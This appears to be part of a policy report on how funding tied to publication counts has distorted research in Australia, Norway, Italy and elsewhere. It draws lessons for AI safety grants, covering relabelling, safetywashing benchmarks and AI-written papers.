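Before discussion, the researchers' preferences between two proposals matched those of others only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not help, and the rate afterwards was 49%. It rose to 68% only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, which were 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and limited how often any proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimated that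 experts would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%.

The 77% therefore comes from clear cases that the study had selected for agreement, and it has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. It measures agreement, not whether the preferred projects would have succeeded. Real applications may also differ more in quality than proposals from a single AI model, which would make them easier to rank.

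The researchers also had little time. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that they had about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, which matches the study's schedule. More time might improve agreement, or it might show that specialists disagree about what matters. A funder could find out by giving the same applications to two separate panels for a full day each, which would cost little compared with a grant of $2–3 million. If the panels still disagreed about the middle of the list, the funder could fund the proposals that both ranked highly and draw lots for the rest.

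## What happened where money followed publication counts

Several countries have written publication counts or citations into their rules for awarding research money or promotions. Their experience is the best available guide to what might happen if funders began to reward AI safety papers.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975. In research, the number of papers is a fair guide to the amount of work as long as people publish only when they have something to report. Paying them for each paper gives them another reason to publish.

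Researchers can respond to the reward in four ways:

- They can do more research, which is what the funder wants.
- They can write thinner papers, for example by splitting one study into three.
- They can game citations, by citing themselves or trading citations with colleagues.
- They can relabel their work, describing existing research in the words the funder rewards without changing it.

Suppose a laboratory publishes 10 papers a year before a new reward for publishing and 15 a year afterwards. The extra five could report additional studies, or the laboratory could be splitting the same research into more papers. The count is 15 in both cases, so telling which happened requires other evidence, such as where the papers appeared, who cited them or what the researchers did differently.

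### Australia's price per paper

In 1995 the Australian government added publication counts to the formula that divided part of its research money among universities. Every refereed journal article earned the same amount, whether it appeared in Nature or in a journal that few people read.

In *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), Linda Butler of the Australian National University found that Australia's share of the papers in a leading citation index had risen by 25% in a decade. However, its citation impact had dropped from sixth among 11 wealthy countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993 and was still falling further behind. Butler blamed funding by publication count.

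Butler (2004) calculated in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?* that a journal article was worth 761 Australian dollars to a university in 1996 and 3,307 by 2002. Butler also sorted journals into quarters by how often other papers cited their articles, and tracked Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter.

| Journals, by citation rate | Change in share, 1981–85 to 1988–92 | Change in share, 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
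|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Bottom quarter | −4% | +100% |

Growth was fastest where publishing is easiest, as would be expected if universities were trying to raise their publication counts. Butler also checked other explanations. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers had risen no faster than before. Hospitals, government agencies and the national science organisation, which the formula did not cover, showed no similar turning point. These comparisons are the best part of the design, because a change in the database or the national economy should have affected those sectors too. They cannot rule out causes specific to universities, which had gone through a major reorganisation in 1988.

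The timing weakens the claim about impact. Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, two years before publications entered the formula. Universities began reporting their publications that year and may have anticipated the change, but the formula is unlikely to explain most of a decline that began so early.

*Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom, 2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series and reached the opposite conclusion, that the quality of Australian research had improved along with its quantity and that any effect of the funding on quality was positive. *When social scientists disagree* (Martin, 2017) examined how two analyses of the same country could differ so much.

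The dispute is difficult partly because total and average impact can move in opposite directions. If a country has 100 papers with ten citations each and adds 50 with four each, its total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,200 while its average per paper falls from ten to eight. But this distinction can't settle the dispute, because van den Besselaar and colleagues reject the claim that impact declined at all.

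Neither side has shown what the formula caused. *Introduction: Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, a review of almost 50 years of research on such effects, applies three tests: the cause must come before the effect, the two must vary together, and the researcher must rule out other causes. It finds that studies of national evaluation systems meet these tests only in part. For example, Butler cited in support a study that credited a Spanish bonus scheme with a surge in Spanish papers, but in 2011 other researchers compared participants in the scheme with a control group and could not confirm that conclusion.

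In 1999 the government proposed dropping publications from the funding formula because counting them seemed to encourage volume at the expense of quality, but it kept them after the universities' association objected. For more than half the universities, especially the smaller ones, publications brought in a larger share of their money from the main research fund than the 10% the formula notionally allotted to publications. One university later complained that collecting and checking publication records cost more than the funding they brought in.

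### Norway's weighted count

Norway tried to avoid the Australian problem by paying more for papers in better journals. Its publication indicator, introduced in 2004, divides journals into two levels. The upper level is meant to hold about a fifth of each field's publications, and an article there earns three points instead of one. Institutions share the points for joint papers, so adding a coauthor from another institution doesn't bring in extra money.

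In *Impacts of performance-based research funding systems*, Aagaard, Bloch and Schneider (2015) reported on an evaluation of how the indicator worked and how it affected publishing. Norwegian output grew strongly, while its average citation impact stayed roughly level. In a 2016 follow-up, Schneider and others compared Norway with Australia and argued that, because the indicator takes quality into account, Norwegian researchers had not shifted towards low-impact journals.

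*Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* objected that the comparison's own evidence contradicted its conclusion. Schneider and colleagues replied in 2017 that they had not meant to make a causal claim. The two countries introduced their systems about a decade apart, and a comparison of two countries can't separate the effect of weighting journals from the effects of their other differences. Norway's experience shows that a country can pay for publications without a visible collapse in impact, but it is unknown whether the weighting was the reason.

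### Italy's citation thresholds

Italy rewarded citations as well as papers. Under a 2010 reform, researchers in the sciences and engineering who wanted a permanent post or a promotion first had to pass at least two of three thresholds, for journal articles, citations and the h-index. The thresholds were originally the median scores of people who already held the post. Self-citations counted, so candidates could raise their scores by citing themselves.

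Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for signs of gaming in national data. Checking individual self-citations would miss colleagues who agree to cite one another, so they measured what they call inwardness:

inwardness = citations to a country's papers from papers with an author in that country / all citations to the country's papers

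Italy's inwardness rose from 20.6% in 2000 to 30.7% in 2016. The table shows the increases in percentage points for Italy and four of the ten countries in the comparison.

| Country | 2000–2008 | 2008–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| United States | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |

Inwardness in the ten other countries rose by an average of about 3.6 points in the second period. If Italy's had risen by the same amount, it would have been about 26% in 2016. Italy also had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields, so the cause is unlikely to be a peculiarity of one discipline.

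The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the new rules took effect. Baccini and colleagues point out that their measure assigns citations to the year of the cited paper. A researcher who responded to the rules in 2012 by citing a paper from 2009 would therefore raise the figure for 2009. This is a reasonable explanation for the early start, but it also makes it impossible to tell from the data exactly when the change began.

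More international collaboration would raise inwardness too, because a joint paper counts as Italian when it cites Italian work. Baccini and colleagues found no unusual rise in Italian collaboration. They also thought it implausible that Italian researchers had narrowed their subjects in most fields at once and only in Italy. They gave less attention to growth in output. They note that large countries have high inwardness because they have more papers that can cite domestic work, so if Italian output grew faster than other countries', that would explain some of the increase.

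D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, replied with data on about 100,000 of the world's most-cited scientists. The typical Italian on the list cited their own work about as often as the typical German, Japanese or French scientist. Forty-eight of the 2,303 Italians (2.1%) cited themselves at least as often as others cited them, compared with 0.2% to 0.6% in the other five countries studied. D'Antuono and Ciavarella considered this group too small to worry about. They also noted that Italy had more scientists on the list for 2017 than on a list covering whole careers, and credited the evaluations for the difference.

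But a list of the most-cited scientists would include few of those just below a threshold, who had the most to gain from inflating their scores. Baccini and colleagues describe a study by Seeber and others, which found that in four research areas, scientists who needed to meet the thresholds significantly increased their self-citations after 2010. Comparing scientists who needed the citations with those who did not comes much closer to showing cause than a national trend does.

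### Cash for papers

*Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared three kinds of reward using records of papers submitted to the journal Science from 30 countries from 2000 through 2009. During those years, China, South Korea and Turkey introduced cash bonuses for individual authors. Germany and Spain tied salaries or promotion to publications, and six other countries tied institutions' funding to them. South Korea's science ministry paid about $3,000 for a paper in a leading journal, and bonuses at some Chinese institutes reached at least half of a researcher's salary.

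The statistical model compared each country with itself before and after its policy, allowing for research spending and for worldwide changes from year to year. The table gives the estimated changes, with 95% confidence intervals calculated for this report from the published standard errors.

| Type of reward | Submissions to Science | Papers published in Science |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | +46% (35% to 59%) | −2% (−46% to +78%) |
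| Institutional funding | +24% (17% to 32%) | +21% (−6% to +56%) |
| Salary or promotion | +12% (6% to 18%) | +34% (11% to 63%) |

The data can't show whether the bonuses affected publication success, although The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011) reported that they had no effect. *Science* accepts so few papers from the countries concerned that the interval is wide, and publications could have risen as much as submissions did or fallen by nearly half. The evidence that submissions rose is much stronger, and each extra submission takes up editors' time even when they reject it.

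Franzoni and colleagues say they could not test for causality because the countries may have made other changes at the same time. The evidence on cash comes from only three countries, and the evidence on careers from only two, so one unusual country could change either result. China introduced its bonuses in 2001, which leaves only one earlier year for comparison.

In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities and institutes to stop paying bonuses for papers and to stop relying directly on counts of indexed papers in hiring and promotion. They asked evaluators to judge a few representative works instead. The reversal shows that officials thought the old rewards did harm, but its effects are hard to measure because it coincided with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

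### Adopting the funded word

None of these national schemes targeted a particular research topic, although Turkey's paid twice as much for a social science article as for one in the hard sciences. A programme that does, such as one for nanotechnology or AI safety, gives researchers a reason to use the topic's vocabulary.

The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and other governments set up their own programmes. Nanotechnology usually means work on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across. Chemists and materials scientists had studied such structures for decades under other names, so many of them could apply for the new money without changing their research.

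*Measuring the development of a common scientific lexicon in nanotechnology* (Arora, Youtie and colleagues, 2014) tracked the vocabulary of nanotechnology papers over 21 years. The share using a word that began with "nano" rose from under 10% in the early 1990s to nearly 80% by 2010. Some of this rise must reflect a new field settling on shared terms, and Arora and colleagues could not separate that effect from the influence of policy. The trend began before the American programme, which suggests that funding was not the only cause. The results do show that a keyword search for "nano" would have greatly exaggerated the growth of the research itself.

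Companies had similar reasons to use the word "nanotechnology". *Hedging Your Bets* (Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley, 2013) examines how executives used the label. Some claimed it, some avoided it and others were vague, and their choices did not depend only on their firms' capabilities.

AI safety is open to the same problem. The main counts classify papers by title and abstract, the parts an author can most easily rewrite for a new funder. If 2% of AI papers concern safety and one in 30 of the others gets a convincing safety abstract, the measured share rises to 5.3% without any new experiments. Silva and Oduro's rule that safety must be a real aim of the paper would exclude papers that mention safety only in passing, but not papers that present old work as mainly about safety.

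Nobody appears to have measured how much of the recent growth in safety's share came from relabelling. An analyst could take authors who published their first safety paper after a large grant programme opened, and compare that paper's methods, data and references with those of their earlier papers. If the introduction were the only difference, relabelling would be the likely explanation.

### Safety tests that measure capability

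Relabelling can also affect the results papers report. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether standard tests of AI safety measure anything beyond a model's capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress in safety.

Researchers combined the scores of dozens of language models on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They then calculated how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the capability ranking. If a safety test ranks five models in order of capability except that two neighbours are swapped, the rank correlation is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The safety score then adds little information beyond the capability score.

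Scores on many safety tests correlated strongly with both capability and the amount of computing used in training. This was true of a widely used test of truthfulness, but generally not of tests of resistance to jailbreaks. A company could therefore raise its scores on some safety tests just by training a larger model.

A test with a high correlation may still be relevant to safety. A model that knows more may tell users fewer falsehoods, which benefits them whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues are more concerned with where to direct safety research. If ordinary capability work will improve a property anyway, money set aside for safety may do more good elsewhere. That argument is strong for choosing grants but weaker for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because a regulator cares about how the model behaves, not which team improved it.

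A low correlation doesn't guarantee a good test either, because a test that assigned scores at random would also have one. The correlations also depend on the models available at the time and could change as developers train against particular tests. A funder could reasonably ask applicants to report the correlation and explain why their test measures something that matters, but automatically rewarding low correlations would create another target to game.

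### Papers written with AI

Language models make papers easier to write, so publication counts can rise even where no one has changed the rewards for publishing. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million papers posted to three preprint sites between January 2018 and June 2024. To identify machine-written text, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and looked for the statistical traces it left. They counted each author as using AI from the first abstract that showed these traces, then compared the author's later output with that of similar authors whose abstracts showed none.

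Adopters posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv (life sciences), and 59.8% more on SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI subfields to keep the boom in AI research from distorting the comparison, which means their estimates don't apply directly to AI safety.

The study doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. People who adopt it may be more ambitious or have several papers nearly ready. The method can date adoption only from a paper, so the measured start tends to fall when the author was already productive. Authors who heavily edit AI-generated text may be counted as non-adopters, which would make the difference look smaller. The models in the study are also old, and current ones can do far more of the research.

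AI adoption could affect comparisons of publication counts between countries. On arXiv, the estimated increase in papers was 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. If two countries each published 100 papers and all their authors adopted AI with these effects, one would publish 143 and the other about 124. The first country's share of their combined output would rise from 50% to almost 54%, perhaps only because English had become less of an obstacle.

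Good writing has also become a less reliable sign of good research. Among papers without traces of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or conference, but among papers with such traces, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

AI-assisted text is already common in computer science, the field that produces most AI safety papers. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) put its prevalence in the field's papers at up to 22% by September 2024. Cohen's *AI is flooding peer review* reports that submissions to the management journal Organization Science rose by 42% after ChatGPT appeared, and that papers with heavier AI use were more likely to be rejected.

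Submissions in theoretical computer science have since risen more sharply. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, had about 800 submissions in each of 2025 and 2026, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the problem to AI tools that let people make progress on important questions without understanding them. It also notes that ICLR submissions rose from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

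The organisers responded by requiring more from authors for each submission. STOC limits each author to five papers, shows reviewers the authors' names and requires authors to post the paper publicly before the deadline. Authors must also disclose substantial use of AI and supply a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the work. STOC received 1,665 submissions, more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee had thought reasonable to expect, but there might have been many more without the rules. The committee calls the rules experiments, and counting submissions won't be enough to tell whether they improved the papers.

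Such growth makes a raw count of AI safety papers harder to interpret. Counts of accepted conference papers are somewhat less inflated, because reviewers reject weak work, but they also depend on how many papers the organisers accept. If ICLR accepts the same proportion of submissions as before, its programme will triple in a year. Safety's share of all papers is a little more reliable, since AI speeds up other research too. It could still mislead if AI makes some kinds of safety paper especially easy to produce, such as a new set of test questions for language models.

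### Rules for using the numbers responsibly

Three documents set out the best-known safeguards. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which grew out of a 2012 meeting of journal editors and publishers, has the narrowest main demand. Its signatories agree not to judge an individual article or researcher by a journal's impact factor (the average number of citations to its recent papers), including in funding decisions.

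The Leiden Manifesto, which Diana Hicks and four colleagues published in Nature in 2015, offers ten principles for evaluating research. Numbers should support expert judgement instead of replacing it, comparisons should allow for differences between fields, and the people being evaluated should be able to check the data. Evaluators should read a researcher's work before judging it. They should also use several indicators, because a single one is easier to game, and revise them regularly.

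The European *Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment* (2022) calls for the most change from institutions. Its signatories commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, abandoning inappropriate uses of impact factors and the h-index, and not using institutional rankings to assess researchers. They also promise to publish an action plan and report on their progress.

There is little evidence on whether responsible metrics work. Baccini and colleagues argue that Italy shows their limits, because Italian researchers gamed a system that combined three indicators with expert committees. This is good evidence against relying on several indicators alone, but a weak test of the manifesto as a whole. Candidates had to pass a fixed numerical threshold before anyone read their work, which conflicts with the manifesto's principle on judging individuals.

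Excluding self-citations, as D'Antuono and Ciavarella recommend, takes little effort and would remove the easiest way to inflate citation counts, but it would not catch colleagues who cite one another. Relying more on expert judgement also has drawbacks, because experts disagree and may favour well-known institutions. Counting signatories shows how popular a declaration is, but not whether the signatories' committees behave differently. A funder could test that by having some panels assess applications with publication metrics and others assess the same applications without them, then comparing their choices.

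### Paying for AI safety

Most of the evidence above concerns funding formulas that reward universities, or promotion rules that reward individuals, for publishing on any subject. AI safety funders mostly award grants for proposed work on a chosen topic. Grant-holders don't receive 3,307 dollars for each additional paper, so the Australian results don't predict how many thin papers a safety grant would produce. The results become more relevant if a funder renews grants based on how much the holders have published.

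The Italian results apply more directly to a fellowship or hiring scheme with a minimum citation score. AI safety is a small field in which many researchers know one another, and a few friendly citations could lift a junior applicant over the minimum. The warning about rewards that become hard to withdraw also applies, because organisations that do well under a publication target will have a reason to defend it.

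Relabelling is the most serious risk for a funder that pays for a topic, and of the responses to funding, it is the one on which the national studies provide the least evidence. A company could also relabel work to meet part of the proposed one-third spending target, and neither a paper count nor a spending total that the company compiled would reveal this.

When papers become easier to write, there is also less reason to judge grants by how many papers they produce, whatever the topic. Before renewing a grant, a funder could ask a specialist to read the holder's two or three best papers and compare them with work from before the award. The specialist could check whether the experiments had changed or only the way they were described, and whether anyone else had used the results. This would take a day or two per grant, and applicants would find it harder to manipulate than a publication count.
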